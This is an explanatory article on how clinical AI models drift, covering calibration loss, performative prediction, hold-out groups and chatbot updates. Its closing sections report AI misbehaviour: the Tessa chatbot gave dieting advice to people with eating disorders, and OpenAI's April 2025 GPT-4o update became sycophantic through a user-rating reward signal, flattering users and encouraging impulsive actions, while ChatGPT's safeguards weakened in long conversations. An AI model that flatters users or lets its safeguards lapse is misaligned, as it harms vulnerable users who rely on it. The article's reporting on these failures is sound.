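In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) trained models on patients who had surgery at a Munich hospital before April 2020 to predict who would die around the time of an operation. The steadier model's AUC was 0.951 before the pandemic, 0.914 in the first wave, 0.931 in the months after it and 0.944 in the second wave. Only 22 of the 2,251 first-wave patients died, so chance could explain the drop. If the drop was real, it was temporary, and an early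 update would not have helped. A model also trained on first-wave patients had an AUC of 0.907 in the following months, compared with 0.931 for the one trained without them.

### An upgrade to the X-ray equipment

A change in equipment can shift a model's scores even when the patients stay the same. The University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* describes a retrospective study of about 55,000 screening examinations by NHS Grampian, in the north-east of Scotland. The researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI scan reader, on mammograms from 2016 to 2019 and compared its output with the screening service's decisions.

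Mia underperformed from the outset at the threshold its developer supplied. It would have recalled 48% of the women for further tests, while the service had recalled 5%. It ranked the women very well (AUC 0.95), but its scores were far too high for the threshold on this model of X-ray machine. Nobody had evaluated it on that model before. The researchers gave the developer a sample of local mammograms so it could choose a better threshold.

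With the new threshold in place, Mia's recall rate jumped partway through the study, at a different date on each of four machines. Each jump coincided with an upgrade to the machine's own software. Mia itself had not changed, but it would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in any month under the old software and between 24% and 39% under the new one, roughly three times as many. A change in the women who came for screening is unlikely to explain this, because the jump followed each machine's upgrade rather than happening on a single date. The radiologists who did the first reading of each mammogram recalled about 4% to 7% of women per month before the upgrade and 3% to 8% after it, with no loss of accuracy. The upgrade probably altered the images in ways that affected Mia but made little difference to radiologists.

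Under the definitions used for Epic's models, this is drift, not malfunction. The upgraded machines worked as their manufacturer intended and produced real images, but the model had learned from images that looked slightly different. Setting a separate threshold for each version of the software largely solved the problem. Mia would then have recalled 13% of women and found 91% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 86% for the first radiologist.

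The study used stored images, so the upgrade led to no unnecessary recalls. In live use, a tripling would have been hard to overlook, because radiologists would have had to deal with the extra cases. An upgrade that lowered the scores would be more dangerous, because the missed cancers would emerge only over the following years. The Scottish data give no reason to think that upgrades shift scores in one direction more often than the other.

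Mia was still used after these results. In a later prospective study, which combined live use with simulated workflows, AI support helped the same service find 11 more cancers, an increase of 10.4%. According to the University of Glasgow, a trial planned to begin in autumn 2025 will test several AI readers on 660,000 women across the UK.

### Ten years of slow change

Pandemics and software upgrades happen at known times, so their effects are easier to find than those of gradual changes in patients and treatment. Over time, though, gradual changes can make a model's probabilities less accurate than sudden ones do. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes two long studies that show this.

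Davis and colleagues used 2003 admissions to VA hospitals to build models that predicted which patients would develop acute kidney injury, then tested them on later patients up to 2012. The share of patients with a kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%, and the models increasingly overestimated the risk, although their AUC stayed at around 0.75. Patients had also become older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, so a model that linked these factors to higher risk could predict more injuries even as the actual rate fell.

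*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compares seven regression and machine learning methods on predictions of kidney injury and of death within 30 days of admission. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but lost calibration. Random forests and neural networks, which are more complex, lost less than regressions did. They can represent combinations of patient characteristics that a simple regression leaves out, which may make them less sensitive to a new mix of patients.

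The other study followed EuroSCORE, a formula that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, through 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE predicted 5.6% on average. At the end, 2.8% died and it predicted 7.6%. Its average prediction had gone from about a third above the actual death rate to nearly three times that rate, yet its AUC moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend.

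The two measures can diverge because better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare lower the risk for almost everyone without much changing how patients rank by risk. The researchers also thought that surgeons had become more willing to operate on frail patients, which would raise the predictions further. The harm depends on how doctors use the predicted risk. They could still use it to compare two patients. But if a surgeon had refused to operate above a predicted risk of 10%, by 2011 they could have been turning away people whose real risk was nearer 4%.

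### Four models in live use

Most studies of drift apply a model to old records. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) instead followed four AI models that staff at a large healthcare organisation were using in routine care. Each had passed its tests before launch, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the 18 to 24 months of observation.

The table gives AUC and calibration slope at three stages. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so patients with high scores are at lower risk than predicted and patients with low scores are at higher risk than predicted.

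| Model | AUC: before launch, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before launch, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from CT and MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

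All four models declined in both AUC and calibration. In the ward and sepsis models, calibration clearly worsened in the first six months, while AUC hardly changed. The imaging model's AUC fell more than that of the others, but its calibration worsened less than that of the ward and sepsis models.

Loss of calibration had its strongest and most consistent association with missing inputs, and almost none with changes in patients' age and other demographics. Over time, recent vital signs, laboratory results and nursing entries were more often missing when the ward and sepsis models calculated a score. Late data had a similar association in three of the four models. A hospital's model could therefore get worse even if its patients and their illnesses stayed the same, for example because staff recorded a blood pressure an hour later.

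These are associations in four anonymous models at one organisation, analysed by a single author, and they do not prove that missing data caused the decline. Some of the decline may also reflect successful treatment, because the ward and sepsis models prompted staff to act, and when staff prevent an event, the high score that preceded it looks like an overestimate. Still, the study is one of the few to follow several models in real use for this long, and like the older work, it found that calibration tends to deteriorate first.

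### Studies that found little drift

Some models' performance has stayed stable. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time* (Handler, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a model that helps doctors decide which inpatients to talk to about their wishes for the end of life. The model predicts death between 5 and 90 days after admission from only 13 inputs, such as age, blood albumin and the number of recent hospital visits. The study compared 47,750 hospital visits in 2018 with 29,062 in 2021. At the lower of two thresholds, positive predictive value was 25% in 2018 and 26% in 2021, and sensitivity was 58% and 59%. The thresholds were fixed probabilities, so a large loss of calibration would probably have changed these figures. However, the comparison skips 2020, so it would have missed a temporary dip in performance.

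*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, published in 2026, reports a test of how quickly training data go out of date. The researchers trained a separate mortality model on each year of Hong Kong intensive care admissions from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.85 for the 2008 model and 0.88 for the 2017 model. The test did not cover calibration, which is where EuroSCORE and the kidney models failed.

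A study of two German hospitals is harder to interpret. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, used a dataset of about 370,000 cases to train models at each hospital to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury, then tested them on records from later years. AUC did not change significantly for any of the six models. Calibration shifted for some of the sepsis and delirium models, but net benefit did not differ significantly between years. The researchers, some of whom worked for the software company Dedalus HealthCare, concluded that the models had lost none of their clinical usefulness.

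Net benefit gives little weight to false alarms when the threshold is low, as it was here, so it could have stayed steady while the work of answering alerts grew. At one hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Even if the model had caught every case, its positive predictive value would have fallen from about 14% to under 10%, and staff would have faced about 45% more alerts without finding any more patients with sepsis. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suggest that longer patient records gave the model more chances to raise an alert. Alert rates did not rise at the other hospital.

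The best evidence of good performance in live use comes from India, where an AI model from Google has screened more than 600,000 people for eye damage caused by diabetes. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew a random sample of photographs about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023 and asked ophthalmologists to grade them. In 4,537 photographs from 45 sites, the model's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% and its specificity (the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged) was 96.4%. The few severe cases that it underrated still received a high enough grade for referral. Results for the broader category of sight-threatening disease were similar to those of earlier studies.

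This is reassuring about the model's overall quality but is less informative about drift. The researchers, several of whom work for Google, pooled all the years and did not report a trend. The sample contained only 146 severe cases, or about eight a quarter, which is too few to detect anything but a large decline. It also left out photographs on which the three graders could not agree, which are likely to be the difficult ones.

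### How common is drift?

Papers on medical AI sometimes state that more than 90% of models get worse with time. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), for example, cites such a figure in a passage on the need to monitor commercial clinical tools. The number appears to come from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset.

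None of those combinations predicted a patient's health. The researchers applied four kinds of model to 32 datasets: 15 on flight delays at US airports, 11 on share prices, 2 on the weather in Basel and 4 on how long outpatients at a hospital waited for an examination. For each combination they simulated 20,000 launches, training on one year of data and testing at a random later date. Some models stayed accurate for years, including one for patient waiting times. Others performed well for a long time and then failed abruptly, with no obvious change in the data. The work is useful evidence that models can age in different ways, but there is no basis for using the 91% as a rate for clinical models. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review from late 2026, makes the same point about tools that read tissue samples.

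Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) give a better estimate in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*. They used insurance records of over 1.6 million people, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, to predict 242 outcomes over the next three months, including diagnoses, procedures and abnormal laboratory results. For each outcome and year from 2015 to 2020, they trained one model on the previous year and another on the current year, then tested both on current patients. They counted a shift if the newer model did better by a statistically significant and large enough margin. This design separates outdated models from outcomes that have become harder to predict, because the newer model would do badly on those outcomes too.

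Across the whole population, 9.7% of the 1,010 combinations of outcome and year showed a shift. In 93.0%, an algorithm found a group of patients for whom the older model was worse. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the algorithm searched for patients whom the older model served badly and counted any group with enough people to test, however small its share of the population. It could also define a group by the outcome itself. For instance, if doctors began screening for a cancer at 45 instead of 50, the affected group would be people between those ages who turned out to have it, and a clinic could not identify them in advance.

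Ji and colleagues looked only one year back, so the proportion of outdated models would probably be higher after five years. But they built their models for the study, and the models hospitals actually use may predict outcomes that change less over time. Their result suggests that in a typical year most models get only slightly worse on average, but that performance declines more for some patients than the average shows.

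How much a model drifts therefore depends on the model and on how a hospital uses it. Van Calster and colleagues argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually an unstated one, because patients, treatments and measurements keep changing. They are right about the changes, but not every model steadily declines as a result. The performance of the mortality model with 13 inputs barely changed during a pandemic, while Mia's recall rate tripled after a routine upgrade. Age and albumin mean much the same from one year to the next. Models that depend on fine image texture, or on how promptly a ward enters its data, seem more vulnerable to drift, though nobody has tested this systematically.

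How much a model appears to worsen also depends on what researchers measure. AUC fell by at most 0.07 in the four live models and hardly at all in the CAN, kidney and EuroSCORE studies, but calibration worsened in every one of these. A hospital that checked only AUC could have used EuroSCORE for a decade without learning that its predictions had become almost three times too high.

No one knows how often clinical models drift in live use. In 2025, Brant and colleagues believed they had published the first large report on how an approved eye-disease model performed after launch. The FDA had cleared the first such device seven years earlier. Companies and hospitals choose whether to publish these results, and a company whose model had got worse would have less reason to do so.

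## When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

New patients, treatments and equipment can cause drift, but a model can also cause its own drift when staff act on its output. This is called performativity. The term comes from philosophy, where a performative statement carries out an action, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term's use for predictive models to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

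A model is more likely to change the outcome it predicts when that outcome is a future event, such as shock, readmission or death, because staff have time to intervene. Preventing the event is usually the reason for using the model. A model that reads mammograms has little influence on the outcome it reports, because reading the scan does not change whether a woman has a tumour.

### A helpful alert that looks wrong

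*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns staff when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop low blood pressure within six hours. Staff respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not fall. When evaluators later compare predictions with outcomes, they count the alert as false, even though the patient's blood pressure might have fallen without it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that developers build such models using data from patients whose treatment the model had not yet influenced.

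The hospital with 10,000 patients shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 500 patients will deteriorate if nobody acts on the alerts, and the model flags 1,350 patients, including 400 of those 500. Staff then start treating every flagged patient.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents half of flagged cases | Treatment prevents three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 500 | 300 | 200 |
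| Flagged, deteriorate | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged, stay stable | 950 | 1,150 | 1,250 |
| Not flagged, deteriorate | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 12% | 13% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% | 7% |

The model and the patients are the same in every column, but the most effective treatment produces the worst figures. Calibration also gets worse. If the predicted risks add up to 500 and only 300 patients deteriorate, the model seems to overestimate risk by two thirds. If a hospital switched it off for this reason, 200 more patients would deteriorate.

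The number of unflagged patients who deteriorate provides a partial check. The alerts do not change these patients' care, so 100 of them deteriorate in every column. If the model had really lost sensitivity, that number would have risen, and if the illness had become rarer, it would have fallen. The check is less reliable when several things change at once, or when flagged patients draw staff away from unflagged ones.

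*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) classes performative drift as a form of concept drift. The same patient data now indicate a lower risk, because a high score leads to treatment. The review adds that a model can change its inputs. For example, a triage system may alter when patients arrive, and patients who know that a high score brings extra follow-up may exaggerate their symptoms.

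### A prediction that brings about a poor outcome

A model can also lead staff to withhold treatment. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage disease. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

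In an invented example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. When everyone has radiotherapy, 300 of the slow-growing group and 200 of the fast-growing group survive for six months. If doctors withhold it from the fast-growing group, only 100 of that group survive that long. An extra 100 people die within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the groups is wider.

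The general argument uses a simple setting with one treatment, one outcome and one patient characteristic that has two possible values. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment changes for only one of the two groups, so any change in AUC must come from that group. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each case.

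| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The first row shows the radiotherapy example and the last shows a successful deterioration alert. A good AUC on old records offers no protection, because the result does not depend on the model's accuracy before launch. The researchers also simulated many combinations of risk and treatment effect. Some harmful models had a rising AUC even without extreme treatment effects, and the rise sometimes exceeded 0.1.

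Checking calibration would have revealed a change at the cancer centre, because the model still predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and now only 20% do. But a helpful alert also loses calibration. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after launch only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where the treatment makes no difference. In their setting, a model that stays perfectly calibrated is therefore useless for treatment decisions.

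The direction of the error is more informative. If nothing else has changed, fewer bad outcomes than predicted suggest that the model helped, and more bad outcomes than predicted suggest that it did harm. In practice, other things also change. For example, EuroSCORE overestimated risk because surgery and aftercare had improved.

These results give reason to distrust accuracy as a measure of benefit, but they can't settle many real cases, because hospitals seldom treat everyone or no one and most models use many inputs. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that their findings offer a new way to interpret results such as the low AUC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan, but performativity probably explains little of that result. If the model's true sensitivity had been 60%, staff would have had to prevent sepsis in about two thirds of the patients it correctly flagged to bring the measured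 sensitivity down to 33%.

The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This does not show that the score has harmed anyone, since treatment may really be futile for those patients.

### Retraining on altered records

Retraining a model on records it has already influenced can make matters worse. In the hospital example, 30% of flagged patients deteriorate if nobody acts, but treatment halves that to 15%. A model retrained on the records of treated patients would put their risk at about 15%. If the alert threshold were 20%, the model would stop flagging these patients, staff would stop treating them early, and 200 more would deteriorate. The next retraining would restore the higher scores, and the cycle would repeat.

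When staff adjust treatment to the level of risk, repeated retraining may bring the scores to a steady value. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. The score might settle at about 30%. Staff would then give a milder treatment than the patient needs, which leaves the real risk at 30%. The score is accurate, but the patient is worse off than with full treatment. Kehrenberg and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again, which does not imply that patients are doing well.

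Self-fulfilling predictions can become more extreme with each update. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model for allocating ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After several years of this, retraining lowers the prediction for similar patients to 0%. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some of them, but no one could tell from the records, because none of them received it.

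Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the possible damage in a simulation published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023. They used data from 130,000 critical care admissions at two US health systems, Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. The losses in the table are those given in ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, and the explanations follow Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*

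| Scenario | What goes wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain a mortality model after a period of use | Treatment has changed the link between patients' data and death | 9–39% of specificity after one retraining |
| Developers build a mortality model after a kidney injury model has been in use | Preventing kidney injury has also prevented some deaths | 8–15% of specificity |
| Both models run at once | Acting on one prediction makes the other out of date | 1–28% of effective accuracy for each model |

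HealthDay (2023) reports that the comparison held sensitivity at 90%, so lower specificity means more false alarms for the same number of detected cases. If the model at the 10,000-patient hospital lost even 9% of its specificity, false alarms would rise from 950 to more than 1,700.

The second and third scenarios matter because hospitals often run several models. A team could build its mortality model carefully and still have to use records distorted by another department's kidney model. No single updating method maintained performance in every case.

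The losses come from a simulation, so they depend on what the researchers assumed about how often staff act and how well treatment works. If staff ignore most alerts, as they do at many hospitals, the records will change much less. Girish Nadkarni, one of the senior researchers, said people should not conclude from the findings that models are unreliable, only that they need maintenance.

### Recording treatment and adjusting for it

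Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients' care the predictions influenced. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest also measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians usually follow it and the model seems to be getting less accurate, successful treatment could be the reason.

Even a complete record of treatment may not show why staff gave it. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can say how far a EuroSCORE II result influenced a decision to operate. It adds that most UK healthcare settings lack the digital systems to record this.

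Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that patients who had a high score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for a planned comparison group. A doctor who leaves a high-scoring patient untreated often has a reason, such as seeing that the patient looks well. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes an approach similar to studying untreated patients. For decisions about whether treatment is futile, it suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which leaves less data to learn from.

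Causal adjustment is meant to correct for this selection by estimating what would happen to each patient under a particular treatment, or under none. Suppose staff leave one in five of the 1,350 flagged patients untreated, and 80 of those 270 deteriorate. Counting each untreated patient five times gives an estimate that 400 of the flagged patients would deteriorate if none were treated, which is the correct number. Inverse probability weighting makes this kind of calculation separately for patients with different characteristics.

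The estimate is right only if the untreated patients resemble the treated ones in every relevant way that the records do not capture. If staff had picked out 270 patients who looked well, perhaps only 30 would deteriorate. The estimate would then be 150, and a good model would seem poor. Balcarcel and colleagues accept that such methods need detailed data, ideally from randomised trials, and can be too demanding to run in live systems. Hospitals could make the adjustment easier by fixing in advance what staff must do at each score, but this would take away clinicians' discretion. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say it would also bring the score under medical device regulation in the UK.

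### Testing with random predictions

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test for performativity that developers could run before they train a model. The test randomly assigns each person a positive or negative prediction and compares the outcomes of the two groups. Because the predictions are unrelated to anyone's condition, a difference in outcomes is evidence that the predictions caused it.

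In the simplest version, the number of people needed in each group is

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

where a and b are the shares of people with the outcome in the two groups, and 3.841 is the cut-off for significance at the 5% level. If 5% of patients deteriorate without an alert and 2.5% with one, N is about 440. If the second figure is 4.5%, N is about 13,900. These are minimum sizes, at which the expected difference only just reaches significance. A study would need roughly twice as many people to detect the effect four times out of five.

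The test has a serious drawback in medicine because it would give staff false warnings about some patients and false reassurance about others. It also assumes that predictions affect everyone in much the same way, so benefit to one group and harm to another could cancel out. A clear result would show only that predictions influence outcomes, not how accurate a particular model is. Gower-Winter and Krempl tested the method on simulated effects and existing datasets, not in a hospital.

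### Withholding scores from a random group

A hospital can instead keep the model's real predictions but withhold them from the doctors of a randomly chosen group of patients, known as a hold-out set. These patients can still have the same treatments as everyone else. Their outcomes show how well the model predicts risk under usual care, and developers can retrain the model on these patients' records, which its predictions haven't influenced. Comparing their outcomes with those of other patients also shows whether using the model improves health.

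Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how large the group should be. If it is too small, the updated model is inaccurate for everyone, and if it is too large, many people miss the benefit of the score. Under their assumptions, the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a population four times as large needs a group only twice as large. They also prove that in large populations this approach leads to better overall outcomes than never updating the model or retraining it on altered records. The proof assumes that risks drift and that a more accurate score leads to better care.

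The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best hold-out size was about 10,300 by one method and about 13,300 by another. The expected number of cases was almost the same for both sizes, at 8,172 and 8,164. The paper's figures imply that withholding the score would cause at most a few dozen of these cases. The example uses synthetic data, and no health service has tested it.

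Hold-out groups can also fail in practice. Doctors who use a score every day may learn its patterns and apply them to patients who have no score. Randomising whole hospitals or areas reduces this problem but creates differences in care between places, and a few hospitals may not represent the rest. Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but volunteers are likely to differ from other patients.

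Randomised trials in which only some units or teams have access to a model face similar difficulties. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such trials the best way to show that a model is safe. Balcarcel and colleagues object that the trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### When withholding is acceptable

Hold-out groups raise an ethical problem because their patients give up a possible benefit for the sake of others. If a score improves care, a doctor has a duty to use it, and most patients would expect that. Medical trials usually rely on equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty about which option is better. Chislett and colleagues argue that a hold-out group for an established model can't rely on equipoise, because either the score helps, which removes the uncertainty, or there is no reason to use it.

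If a hospital instead never updates the model, or retrains it on altered records, the scores may become less accurate for every patient. Chislett and colleagues therefore weigh the harm of withholding a score against the harm of an inaccurate one. This is difficult because both harms tend to be greatest for the most serious illnesses.

They consider a hold-out group defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish model that estimates the risk of emergency admission over the next year. A GP can see the score but also considers many other things, and any harm from a missing score is likely to be small and slow to appear. They reject a hold-out group for Epic's sepsis model because a missed case can kill within hours and hospital patients may be too ill to give meaningful consent. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues likewise accept that where no patient can safely go without a score, a hospital must use a less accurate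 model.

People who object to withholding a sepsis score assume that the score helps. That was doubtful for the first version of Epic's score and is unproven for most authorised AI devices. When it is uncertain whether a score helps, a randomised trial is no harder to justify than other medical trials. The best time to run one is at launch. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh study that introduced an emergency admission model to GP practices in stages, in random order. Practices still waiting for the model served as the comparison group, so no patient had to lose a score that their doctor was already using.

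## When a chatbot that advises people changes

A risk score such as CAN stays the same until someone refits it, and its accuracy drifts because patients or their records change. A chatbot, however, can itself change even when its operator, the organisation that offers it (such as a clinic, charity or employer), does nothing. The operator often rents a large language model, which generates text in reply to text, from a supplier such as OpenAI and adds its own instructions and reference material.

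The supplier may replace the model with a new version, or retire it and force the operator to move to another. The supplier may also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) or adjust the filters that block unsafe answers. If the chatbot looks things up, its answers can change when somebody edits the pages it consults.

Someone who begins to describe a crisis to ChatGPT may get the next reply from a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a plan to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The company later reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was moving such conversations to safer models.

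### Between versions and within a conversation

A change between versions affects every conversation from the day of the update. If the old version is still available, the operator can detect the change by sending the same messages to both versions and comparing the replies. The change is drift, because the service performs differently even if its users are the same. If a wrong setting caused the change, it is a malfunction.

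A chatbot's replies can get worse as a conversation goes on, even though the version stays the same, so tests that use single messages will miss the problem. The decline doesn't carry over to the next person's conversation. Researchers call one form of this "persona drift", but it is closer to underperformance, because the weakness was there on the first day of use.

An average across all conversations can also hide a decline. Suppose 95% of a service's conversations are short. The chatbot handles 99% of the short ones safely but only 90% of the long ones, so it handles 98.55% of all conversations safely. If an update lowers the figure for long conversations to 80%, the overall rate falls only to 98.05%, even though the chatbot now handles twice as many long conversations unsafely.

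Chatbot replies are also partly random, so the same version can answer the same message differently. One bad reply after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update caused it. A fair comparison requires repeating each conversation many times with both versions.

### Tessa and the disputed upgrade

Tessa was a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that built it, with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity. The version the team tested could only choose from prewritten replies. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa as a free service.

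Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes how Tessa gave dieting advice in May 2023, while NEDA was closing its national helpline and promoting the chatbot as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. The replies soon included a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. A focus on losing weight can feed an eating disorder, though many people would find such advice harmless. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots. In its first statement, quoted by Morris (2023) in *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*, NEDA acknowledged only that the chatbot "may have given" harmful information.

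Cass and NEDA both accept that Tessa had gained the ability to generate new text, but they disagree about whether NEDA had agreed to this. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the company had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI during a systems upgrade in 2022, and that NEDA's contract covered it. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said that Cass had never told the charity about the change and that the charity would not have approved it. NEDA also told Cheddar News that its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming", and Futurism quotes Thompson's complaint to the *Wall Street Journal* that nobody had consulted NEDA. None of these accounts quotes the contract, which might settle the matter.

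The upgrade does not explain all of Tessa's bad advice. In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders association, reported that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. Rauws said this text came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If both are right, someone changed the script after the researchers designed it, which would mean that even a chatbot with fixed replies can change without its designers' knowledge.

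NEDA therefore had a warning seven months before it withdrew Tessa. Rauws described another in early 2023, when Tessa generated an answer outside NEDA's guidelines, though Thompson did not know which incident Rauws meant. According to Rauws, Cass dealt with that answer right away and had also quickly removed the advice about snacks. These corrections may have made each problem look like a single badly worded reply, when the software had changed. The tests of the original Tessa no longer applied, because that version could not produce the advice Maxwell received.

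Maxwell was trying the chatbot out, so her screenshots show what it could produce but not how many people with eating disorders received similar advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tessa's operator says it did not know about the change. OpenAI itself updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and tested the update beforehand, but missed its sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how this happened. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

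OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more agreeable. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

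OpenAI's tests before launch did not measure sycophancy. Scores on the standard test sets were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval was an especially poor check because a similar measure had helped to make the model sycophantic, and a sycophantic model would naturally win users' approval.

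OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for only a few days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

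The consequences for health are harder to establish. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. This was a single test with no comparison to the earlier version, so there is no way to tell from it whether the update caused the response.

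OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, and its release notes gave little detail. A therapist whose client used ChatGPT that weekend would have had no reason to suspect that its advice had changed. The company promised to explain even small updates, test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for delaying its release.

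### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI acknowledged in a later post that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal thoughts, but break its own rules after many more messages. OpenAI did not publish how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did. The admission is still good evidence that the problem exists, since the company had access to real conversations and no obvious reason to exaggerate.

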